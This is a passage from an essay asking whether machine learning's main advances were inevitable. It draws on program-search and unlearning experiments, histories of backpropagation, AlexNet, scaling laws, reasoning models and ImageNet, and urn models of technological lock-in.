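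| Little training time (10 passes through the data instead of 100) | A learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten kinds of image to tell apart | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Of all the techniques in these experiments, the shrinking learning rate came closest to being inevitable. It appeared in every run under time pressure, so the true share of such runs that would find it is probably above 88 per cent. It appeared in only a tenth of runs without time pressure. The noise technique resembles dropout, a common human method for training on limited data, but most searches where something like it would have helped didn't find it. With only 30 runs, the true share that would find it could reasonably be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent.

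Real and colleagues could not explain the technique in the last row, which recurred reliably although it isn't standard in human practice. It may exploit a regularity that people have overlooked, or it may just suit the operations used in this search. When runs share a set-up, that set-up may be the reason a technique recurs.

The researchers list some ways their design still restricted the results. Programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that compare examples within a batch. The programs also had no loops, so the search had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. These limits put anything like the transformer far out of reach, so its absence from the results isn't evidence that its invention was contingent.

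### Searches that already know the literature

Later searches have got further by starting with more knowledge. In 2023 a Google team that included several of the AutoML-Zero researchers searched for a better rule for adjusting a network's weights, starting from AdamW, a popular rule that people had designed. The search produced Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses past gradients only to decide the direction. Lion trained some large networks better than AdamW did, but people had already proposed rules based on direction alone. And because the search started from AdamW, it can hardly show whether anyone would have found AdamW.

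The next step was to let language models write the changes. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes this as the idea behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that evolve programs. A language model edits promising programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the best go back to the model to be edited again. FunSearch worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points can fit in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent FunSearch runs found the system's headline result, and the system is path-dependent because its earlier outputs influence its later ones.

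A success rate of 4 in 140 gives a history with a single attempt about a 3 per cent chance of producing the result. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 25 per cent with ten attempts and 98 per cent with 140. A large field can therefore be very likely to make an advance that any particular research team would be very unlikely to make.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that in such systems the language model only proposes candidates, while people design the search procedure and keep it fixed. *AgentDiscover* lets the language model control the search as well.

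Unlike most searches for network designs, *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts with neither an initial design nor a list of permitted ones. AutoML-Zero similarly started from empty programs, but EvoTreeNAD's designs come from a language model trained on decades of machine learning research. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) notes that when researchers simply ask a language model for a design, they rely on its existing knowledge to make the design valid. If such a system proposes attention, it may only be repeating what was in its training data. The newer searches get much further than AutoML-Zero, which had almost no built-in knowledge and reached simple image classifiers, but they aren't independent of the history they might be used to test.

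### Removing an algorithm from a language model

One way around this is to remove a piece of knowledge from a language model and see whether the model can rediscover it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with well-known algorithms, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network.

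They used unlearning, further training that rewards a model for answers that reveal nothing about the target. They then gave the model a programming problem for which the missing algorithm, or a close variant, is the best known solution. They ran 128 trials for each algorithm and hint level, spread over eight versions of the problem. The model could run code and revise its answer after feedback. A solution counted if it passed every test within time and memory limits, so the study measures whether the model regains a capability, regardless of the form its program takes.

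The first version of the paper covered 10 algorithms. Its abstract reported that the strongest model had reinvented half of them without hints and 90 per cent with detailed hints. The latest version covers 20 algorithms and is much more cautious. It describes the task as recovery, stresses that 9 of the 20 never reappeared without hints, and treats the success rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent. The results hardly changed for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model in both versions, which recovered half the algorithms each time. Across the 20 algorithms, its average success rate was 80.7 per cent before unlearning and 30.1 per cent after.

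They call the rate an upper bound because unlearning may leave traces. A model that seems to have unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm may still retain patterns from the thousands of programs that use it. In tests for remaining knowledge, only 72 per cent of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers revealed nothing about the algorithm.

But unlearning can also damage other abilities, which would make the rate too low. One of the other models, Gemma-4-12B, scored 82 per cent on a mathematics competition before unlearning and an average of 68 per cent afterwards. A third model unexpectedly improved at reversing a method of rearranging text. Given detailed hints, it succeeded in 0.8 per cent of trials before unlearning and 37.5 per cent afterwards. The training evidently changed more than the target knowledge, so the rate is only an approximate bound.

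Zhao and colleagues added a second test that leaves the model's knowledge intact and only stops it from writing the names of algorithms. When they blocked "Dijkstra", the model wrote "Dijsktra", and when they blocked that, it wrote "DJikstra". Once they had blocked the misspellings too, average success across four models fell by 23 percentage points. The table shows success rates without hints for two of them, one with 4 billion adjustable numbers and one with 27 billion.

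| Algorithm | Small model, names allowed | Small model, names blocked | Larger model, names blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid (largest common divisor) | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Dijkstra (shortest route) | 100% | 93% | 88% |
| Manacher (longest palindrome) | 95% | 18% | 88% |
| Stoer–Wagner (cheapest way to split a network) | 70% | 0% | 31% |
| Pollard's rho (factors of a number) | 75% | 0% | 38% |

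Without Dijkstra's name, the small model still described picking the nearest unvisited point and updating its neighbours, but without Stoer and Wagner's names, it suggested a simple method that doesn't work. For the harder algorithms, much of what looks like reasoning therefore depends on recalling a name. In any rerun that uses a language model, an apparently new derivation may be recalled instead.

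The experimenters' wording also provides information that the original inventors lacked. Volker Strassen published a fast method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) in 1969. The ordinary method can be done by splitting each matrix into quarters and doing 8 smaller multiplications, while Strassen's needs only 7. Using his method for the smaller multiplications too reduces the work for *n*-by-*n* matrices from about *n*³ steps to about *n*^(log₂ 7), or *n*^2.81. The experimenters ask the model for an algorithm at least that fast. Their request even contains the number 7, and it reveals that such an algorithm exists, which nobody knew before Strassen found one.

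The early choice of approach also seems to matter. Feedback raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate but did not help it recover any additional algorithms. With 128 trials, its first submissions already included every algorithm it could recover. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends strongly on a trial's initial direction, because later revisions mostly refine the same idea. Starting again was more likely to produce something new than continuing to revise. This is path dependence on a small scale, but the models are also small, and a research community has people who start from different places.

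### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner method would be to train a model only on text that predates the invention. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. In principle, someone could give such a model the puzzles that physicists faced in 1913 and see how often it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

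The main difficulty is leakage, when information from after the cutoff gets into the training data. Scanned books carry modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", and a larger model with a 1930 cutoff could name the American president of 1936. Luo and colleagues removed as much of this material as they could, but don't claim to have removed it all.

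A second leak can occur when researchers teach the model to answer questions, because they usually use answers written by modern people or language models. Luo and colleagues required every answer to use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a small set of common words such as "the" and "this". They still used a modern model, Claude Opus, to write the first thousand questions, and people then checked those questions for anachronisms.

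To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, they measured how much probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. If the data contains nothing from after 1913, the model should assign lower probability to descriptions of later events. It did, whereas a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level across the centuries. This is good evidence that most later information is missing, but an average over thousands of events could hide a few leaks, and a single sentence about curved space might spoil a test of whether the model can arrive at general relativity.

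The model is also weak. It correctly answered 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions, while a smaller modern model answered 77 per cent. It might fail to rediscover relativity because it reasons poorly, or succeed because of a leak. Luo and colleagues tested what the model knew about events but not whether it could rediscover anything.

For machine learning, later cutoffs would be more useful. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The training data for a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016 would cover attention inside networks that read one word at a time, but not the transformer. Experimenters could repeatedly ask this model to improve a translation network and count how often it dropped the word-by-word reading.

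### What a fair rerun of machine learning research would need

Such an experiment would need capable researchers who know what people knew at the starting date and nothing later. The models with yearly cutoffs have at most 4 billion parameters, so they might fail simply because they aren't capable enough. Several independently trained models would also be better than many copies of one, because copies share the same habits and their agreement would be weak evidence.

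The goals would need to be chosen as carefully as the starting knowledge. Arthur and Polak's results changed completely when they removed one need, and Strassen's problem shows that a goal can reveal the answer. "Translate better" is a fair goal for 2016, but "process all the words at once" gives too much away. Ideally the simulated researchers would choose some of their own goals, as real ones do, because real researchers might have chosen to work on chess, say, instead of translation.

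Judges would then have to decide which runs had found the method. Unfamiliar notation can lead them to miss a method that is there, as Hadari and Koberda warn, but a test can also find one that isn't. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test of simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether a model can predict its own future. A "model" that describes every state as zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero, and it was accepted for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the model retained any information about the real system, rejected it every time. The judges in a rerun should therefore be tested on programs known to lack attention, as well as on programs that contain it in disguise.

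A method that appears in none of 30 runs could still appear in almost 10 per cent of histories, because 30 runs would all miss a method that common about 5 per cent of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out shares above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 runs. Each run would also have to be long enough that a method that arrives late isn't mistaken for one that never arrives.

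Training that many networks would be expensive but possible on a small scale. The original transformer took twelve hours to train on eight chips, or 96 chip-hours. If each of 300 runs tested 1,000 designs of that size, they would need about 29 million chip-hours on 2017 hardware, or less if researchers screened the designs on smaller networks first. Researchers could also vary the price of parallel computing, with simulated researchers paying 2016 prices in half the runs and ten times as much in the other half. If designs based on attention alone became common only in the runs with 2016 prices, cheap parallel chips would explain more of the transformer's success than the patterns of language do.

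## Were AI's main advances waiting to be found?

Nobody has yet rerun machine learning research on a useful scale, so we have to rely on the one history that happened. It is short and well documented. For most advances we know who made them, what those people had read, and roughly how long the ingredients had existed. As with the older multiples, it matters whether people found an advance independently or copied someone else.

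### Backpropagation

Without backpropagation, the obvious way to find how each of a network's adjustable numbers affects its error is to run the network once, then change each number in turn and run it again. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 of these numbers, so each correction would have taken 18,630 runs. Backpropagation finds all the effects in one backward pass. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes a rule of thumb that calculating a result together with all these effects takes about 1.5 times as much work as calculating the result alone, however many numbers there are.

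People in several fields came up with this trick. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors through long calculations. According to Griewank, Ostrovskii had used it for models of chemical processes about five years earlier, and Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, a year after it became famous among neural network researchers. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber traces the underlying calculation back to control engineers around 1960, who wanted to know, for example, how a small change in a rocket's thrust at each moment would alter where the rocket ended up.

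Neural network researchers then rediscovered backpropagation several times. Paul Werbos had a version by about 1971, partly from trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. David Rumelhart worked it out in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published it in 1985, a year before the paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it popular. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and Werbos's work got little credit until Parker came across it. In a reply reported by Synced (2020), Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart invented it independently, long after people in other fields had.

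Few inventions have as many well-documented inventors as backpropagation, and their aims differed too much for them all to have been following one fashion. Yet it came late. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* argues that a slight generalisation of a method control theorists knew in the 1950s would have produced it, and its author is still puzzled that no early neural network researcher took the step. One obstacle was that people believed real neurons output either 0 or 1, so early networks used units that did the same. In such a network, a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so there is no gradient to send backwards. Bernard Widrow trained single units by gradient descent around 1960, then spent years failing to train two layers of them. Werbos recalled proposing smooth units to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, who replied that everybody knew a neuron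 produced 1s and 0s and that nobody would believe the two of them.

Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, had discussed units with continuous outputs in a 1962 book, which weakens the case Barnett and colleagues could make that smooth units were a missing prerequisite. Knowing the mathematics wasn't enough either, since Larry Ho, who co-wrote a standard textbook on optimal control, sat on the Harvard committee that doubted Werbos's idea. Hinton first responded to Rumelhart by explaining why the method wouldn't work. When Hinton returned to it, none of the ten students in his research group would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend.

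Even backpropagation's success in 1986 didn't last. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Hinton's recollection that machine learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation" after support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier mathematical theory, did better at recognising handwritten digits.

### Image networks on graphics chips

Interest returned in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Each program could make five guesses per image. According to Gundersen, AlexNet's guesses were all wrong for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

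Little about AlexNet's design was new. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and LeCun had been building such networks since the 1980s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares AlexNet with a network LeCun described in 1998. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

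Fei-Fei Li, whose group ran the contest, says AlexNet combined three elements. The first was her own dataset, ImageNet, which had 14 million labelled photographs, though the contest used only about a tenth of them. The second was the graphics chip, which programmers could use for work other than graphics through CUDA, a platform Nvidia announced in 2006. Nvidia's chief executive had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind for CUDA, and downloads of it fell for three years after 2009. The third element was the neural network, which most vision researchers had given up on.

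Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips before AlexNet. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland used one to train large networks, and cut the error on a standard set of handwritten digits to 0.35 per cent. The next year their convolutional networks won a contest for recognising German road signs, with about half the error rate of human readers. The AlexNet paper cites Cireșan's work and notes a resemblance between the two designs, so the two groups don't count as independent inventors of the whole method.

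Hinton's group and Cireșan seem to have started using graphics chips separately. Hinton's group had trained a speech network with CUDA in 2009, before Cireșan published his results, and Microsoft researchers had run convolutional networks on graphics chips in 2006. Several groups had noticed that these chips suited neural networks. By 2014 nearly every team in Li's contest used convolutional networks, but all of them had seen AlexNet win.

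Neural networks might have regained favour through speech recognition instead. By 2012, teams at Microsoft, IBM and Google had all found that deep networks recognised speech better than older methods. This is weaker evidence than fully independent results would be, because Hinton's students had worked with some of those teams.

### Scaling laws

Researchers at three organisations published scaling laws for deep networks within about two years. Hestness's group at Baidu did so in December 2017, and Kaplan's group at OpenAI in January 2020. In between, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a single formula to model size and data together in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). For a network with *m* adjustable numbers and *n* training examples, it is roughly

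error ≈ *an*^(−α) + *bm*^(−β) + *c*

except for very small networks and datasets, where the error levels off at that of random guessing. Here *c* is again the error that no network could remove.

The three papers are better seen as one line of work that moved between organisations than as three independent discoveries. Each later paper cites the earlier ones, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu with some of Hestness's co-authors.

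A more independent case comes from 1993, when Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted power laws to the errors of classifiers trained on small samples, to predict which one was worth training on all the data. They only needed a few datasets and to train the same program on samples of several sizes. So people found the regularity about as soon as they could measure it, but for more than twenty years afterward hardly anyone built a research strategy on it.

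The groups also drew different conclusions from the same regularity. Kaplan's group advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger network. By their estimate, ten times the compute was best used on a network about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73), trained on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and text should instead grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. By then, laboratories had trained very large models on too little text. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to details such as how each group had counted the parameters in small networks.

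### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for attempts that succeed. The announcement included charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer, but it did not explain how to build such a model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5.

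Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained an early version, R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program checked whether the final result was right and the layout correct. Each answer then received a score relative to the others:

*A* = (reward − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

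Both teams had seen o1, which makes the release of their two models on one day less like the case of Bell and Gray. The crudest way to borrow from o1 would have been to train on answers from OpenAI's models, which people at OpenAI reportedly suspected DeepSeek of doing. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably worked without such examples. Guo and colleagues admit, however, that the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

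The method seems to owe less to OpenAI. DeepSeek had published its way of scoring answers against each other in February 2024, seven months before o1, and a month earlier ByteDance researchers had rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot used tree search, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning. Others expected search to matter. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) cites a roadmap for reproducing o1 whose title includes "search and learning". Two teams facing the same uncertainty chose the simpler approach, which is modest evidence that it would recur if history were rerun.

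Both teams certainly learned from OpenAI that large-scale reinforcement learning on language models worked. As with Strassen's multiplication method, it is much easier to look for something you know exists. Judging by the earlier papers, somebody would probably have made the same advance before long without o1, but we can't tell from the record whether it would have taken six months or three years.

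After January 2025, researchers copied openly. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites one project that, according to its title, surpassed an early version of o1 with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

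### How long the lags were

Neural language models also belong on the list. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published one in 2003 that predicted the next word from the words before it. Gundersen sees no real conceptual difference between it and today's leading models. But training was so slow that the idea had little impact for about ten years. In 2010, most practical systems still counted how often short sequences of words occurred.

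| Advance | Prerequisites available | First version | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in neural networks | About 1960, or 1980 if it needed faster computers | About 1971 | 1986, and again after 2012 |
| Neural language models | Late 1980s to 2000 | By 2003 | About 2013 |
| Large image networks on graphics chips | 2006 to 2009 | 2010 to 2012 | 2012 to 2014 |
| Scaling laws | About 1990 for data, 2012 for deep networks | 1993 for data, 2017 for deep networks | 2020 |
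| Reasoning models | 2022 to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| A GPT-4-level model | 2018 to 2020 | 2022 | 2023 to 2024 |

The dates under "Prerequisites available" are judgements, and some could be wrong by decades. One could date backpropagation's prerequisites to 1676, when Leibniz wrote down the chain rule it relies on. One could also date them to the 1980s, which would make Werbos about ten years early rather than late, since Minsky said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation.

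The lags seem to get shorter, which would support Barnett and colleagues' view. The field did grow enormously, and news travels faster than it did when Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish. But part of the trend comes from how we date the prerequisites. For backpropagation, the missing ingredient was an idea that people could have had at almost any time. For recent models, we usually date the prerequisites by compute, which grows so quickly that a leading model can't appear many years after the compute it needs becomes available.

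### The compute for GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues claim that enough compute for GPT-4 first became available around 2020. They don't show their working, but a rough calculation suggests the claim is plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, though OpenAI has never published a figure. Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020, can do up to 312 trillion calculations a second. At a third of that speed, training GPT-4 in 100 days would take about 22,000 chips. At $10,000 each, they would cost $220 million, or about 3 per cent of the $6.7 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that year.

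The date depends, though, on how large a share of the world's chips one project could buy. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, was about 40 per cent as fast, so the same job would have taken about 56,000 of them. Buying that many, roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2018, would have been possible but absurd at the time. But Microsoft announced in 2020 that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics chips. If those were V100s, training GPT-4 on them would have taken about a year and a half.

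A lag measured this way mostly reflects spending. Suppose the largest training run that anyone could pay for doubles at a steady rate. Then

lag = doubling time × log₂(largest possible run / actual run)

If the maximum available compute doubles every year and a laboratory uses a quarter of it, the laboratory's lag is two years. The formula doesn't include the method, so a company that spent the same money on a useless design would have the same lag. A short lag therefore can't show that a design was bound to appear.

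It does show that money was available, at least once investors believed that larger models would be better. Scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, convinced them. If both had come five years later, the chips might have been available long before anyone used them to train such large models, just as the mathematics behind backpropagation was available long before anyone used it to train neural networks.

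Even the supply of chips depended partly on what researchers had done. AlexNet made Nvidia's chips the standard for training neural networks, and the sales that followed paid for faster ones. If neural networks had succeeded at image recognition in 2017 instead of 2012, the compute for GPT-4 would probably have arrived later too.

Google was also developing large language models before the public had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, which it had trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's compute, but it didn't announce a model that it claimed was better than GPT-4 until December 2023. PaLM suggests that a model at GPT-4's level would have been built without OpenAI's decision to build one in 2022, perhaps a year or two later. But Google's researchers had also read about GPT-3 and the scaling laws, so PaLM was not developed independently of OpenAI's work.

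### ImageNet

No investors were waiting for ImageNet when Li began it in 2007, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Most vision researchers worked with small datasets and doubted that their programs would benefit from a huge one. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that choosing and labelling the photographs with students' help would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people for small online tasks, cut that to two years, but the cost still strained her laboratory's budget.

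ImageNet was poorly received at first, and the main computer vision conference of 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then turned it into a contest, which drew 11 teams in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on the previous year's result. She was starting to think her bet on ImageNet had failed when AlexNet arrived.

This is good evidence that the date could have been different. If Li had taken her mentor's advice, Krizhevsky would have had no comparable dataset in 2012, and a network as large as his would have had too few examples to learn from. The episode is weaker evidence that the dataset would never have existed, because image search and Mechanical Turk had recently made it affordable and other people were also moving towards larger collections. A group at MIT had gathered 80 million tiny images by 2008, though with unreliable labels. In June 2012 a Google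 team reported training a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. I would guess a delay of two to five years, though nobody can check this.

Stories like Li's also suffer from selection bias, because people write memoirs about projects that succeeded against advice and seldom about the many that failed. Like FunSearch's many attempts, a few dozen stubborn researchers in a field may produce a success in most reruns, even if each of them will probably fail.

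### Arrival, order, timing and form

The historical record best supports the claim that AI's main advances would have arrived anyway. Backpropagation would probably turn up in nearly every rerun from 1950 in which engineers went on building computers and steering rockets, because people kept needing it for unrelated reasons. Independent discoveries are weaker evidence for the later advances, since their inventors read the same papers and had sometimes shared an office. The argument for those advances relies more on the fact that once data and chips were cheap, many people had the means and a strong reason to try.

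Some advances could only come after others. DeepSeek's way of training R1 required a language model that sometimes got hard questions right. The method compares 16 answers to the same question, and if all of them are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about which to prefer. Other ideas appeared long before anyone had a use for them. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* finds residual connections in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, half a century before researchers had networks deep enough to need them.

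Timing varied most for ideas that needed little equipment. Widrow could have tried smooth units in 1960, and a friendlier committee could have let Werbos publish ten years sooner. It's less clear that AI's capabilities would then have come sooner. If Minsky was right about the computers of 1970, early backpropagation might not have been very useful until computers got faster, as happened with Bengio's language model.

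The form of an advance varied least where the mathematics allowed only one answer. Changing one of a network's weights has a definite effect on the error, so Linnainmaa and Rumelhart had to arrive at equivalent calculations. Specific designs depended more on circumstances. Krizhevsky split AlexNet in two because it didn't fit in the memory of a single graphics chip, and most later designers dropped the split when they had chips with more memory.

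## Could machine learning have settled on different methods?

Krizhevsky's two-part network disappeared once chips had more memory, but other choices may last much longer. If everyone who adopts a method makes it more attractive to the next person, an early lead can grow until hardly anyone uses anything else. Economists call this increasing returns. It could lead researchers to settle on the transformer in one history and a different method in another, even with the same mathematics and the same languages to translate.

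### The urn model

The simplest model of increasing returns is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after *n* draws, every possible number of added red balls, from 0 to *n*, has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1). In each run the share of red balls settles down, because adding one ball to an urn that already holds a thousand hardly changes the share. But it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and a second run will almost certainly settle at a different value.

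In the 1980s Brian Arthur and two mathematicians studied urns with stronger and weaker feedback. Let *x* be the share of red balls and *q* the probability that the next ball is red. One convenient rule is

*q* = *xᵏ* / (*xᵏ* + (1 − *x*)*ᵏ*)

where *k* sets the strength of the feedback.

| Feedback | Chance of adding red when 60% are red | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*k* = ½) | 55% | Every run ends near half red, half blue |
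| Proportional (*k* = 1) | 60% | Every run settles on a different share |
| Strong (*k* = 2) | 69% | One colour takes over, and early draws decide which |

Popularity therefore doesn't always lead to path dependence. With weak feedback, a lead shrinks and every history ends in the same place.

Quality can also matter. Suppose feedback is strong but red is the better method, so we multiply *x*² by 4 in both places where it appears. Red then tends to win when its share is above 20 per cent and lose when it is below. Its advantage makes a bad start less likely and easier to recover from. Even so, the first three draws are all blue in about 7 per cent of runs, which brings red down to exactly 20 per cent.

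Someone who sees a single urn that is 95 per cent red can't tell whether red had an advantage or was just lucky. Economists have had the same problem with the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout because so many had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival layout's superiority was poor. A method's dominance is evidence of harmful lock-in only if we have a separate reason to think another method would have been better.

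### Feedback in machine learning research

Several kinds of feedback in machine learning favor methods that are already popular. Chip makers design for the networks their customers already use. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, includes a feature called the Transformer Engine, for example. Programmers write fast routines for popular operations first, so an unusual network may run slowly even on a chip that could handle it well. Researchers also learn from experience which settings make a familiar design work, and companies hire people who have that experience.

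*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes the result as a very high switching cost. It points to the effort put into TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main software libraries for neural networks, and to the intuitions researchers have built up about such networks. Someone who wanted to classify images with a different statistical approach would have to do without most of this. If their first attempt failed, it would be hard to tell whether the approach was bad or just undeveloped.

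Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, can add to the feedback. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks reinforce particular types of model, which then reinforce the benchmarks. For example, a field that measures progress by accuracy on short texts gives little credit to a design whose main advantage is handling long texts efficiently.

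Fishman and Hancox-Li give two examples of ideas from biology that never caught on. The first is that biological neurons communicate in brief spikes and respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed networks that imitate this since the 1990s, and they could save energy, but ordinary chips run them badly. The second is that a neuron's branches transform each signal before the cell adds the signals together. Adding this step to an artificial network often means changing one line of code, yet hardly anyone has done it. A poor fit with the chips can't explain this. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute it to a lack of interest in imitating biology, but the change may not help much.

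### Evidence for lock-in

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software. Drawing on the early history of computing, she argues that these lotteries can make good ideas look like failures. She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because trying something unusual will cost more.

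Neural networks are a good example of an idea that depended on hardware, since they did badly for years before graphics chips made large ones practical. But we can't work out from examples alone how often an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. We would also need to count the ideas that suited the hardware and failed anyway, and those that succeeded despite suiting it poorly. Nobody has a list of research ideas that recorded how well each one suited the hardware before anyone knew which would succeed.

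It is also easy to misjudge which methods hardware holds back. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which starts from noise or blanks and refines many words together over several passes. But text diffusion models are commonly transformers themselves, trained differently, and parallel chips should suit them rather well because the models work on many words at once.

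Besides historical examples, Fishman and Hancox-Li cite studies that retested old methods. One examined metric learning, in which a program learns to place similar items close together. After correcting for increases in compute, it found very little progress over a decade of papers. Researchers had tuned their new methods carefully, often with more compute, and compared them with older methods that were less well tuned. This is direct evidence that a research community can misjudge which methods are better.

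By 2022 transformers led the largest image classification benchmark, and convolutional networks looked outdated. Zhuang Liu and colleagues retested the older method in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022). Retraining an old convolutional network with modern training techniques alone raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. They then modernised its design as well, and a version similar in size to a leading image transformer reached about 82 per cent, compared with the transformer's 81.3. At least two families of method therefore work about equally well for images, so researchers in another history could have preferred convolution and lost little.

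The broadest claim of this kind is in Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. Mabrok compares science to gradient descent on a landscape where height represents the cost of explaining the world with a given framework:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − η∇*C*(*f*ₜ)

Here *f* is the current framework, *C* its cost, and η the speed at which scientists absorb changes. Each step moves from the current framework to a nearby one with a lower cost, so science can settle on a framework even when a more distant one has a lower cost still. Mabrok argues that habits of thought, notation, institutions and politics all make that framework harder to leave.

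No one has measured *C*, so the equation restates the claim without testing it. The comparison with machine learning also counts partly against Mabrok's argument. He thinks the landscape has many traps in part because it has so many dimensions, but researchers who train very large networks seldom find that gradient descent stops in a valley much worse than the others, because with millions of directions available, at least one usually leads down.

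Mabrok's cases are also mixed. In the early twentieth century, British mathematicians rejected a theory of lift that was developed in Göttingen and used by German engineers. Mabrok attributes the theory's eventual adoption to victory in war, but Germany lost. The two rival schools ended up with the German theory because it worked, which looks more like convergence than lock-in.

### An alternative history with recurrent networks

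The transformer is a better test, because one researcher tried to build what might have existed without it. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) imagined a history in which "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, was never published. He doubted that research would have stalled, and went back to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997 and was the standard recurrent design before the transformer. An LSTM updates a running summary at each word, using learned "gates" that control what to keep and what to discard.

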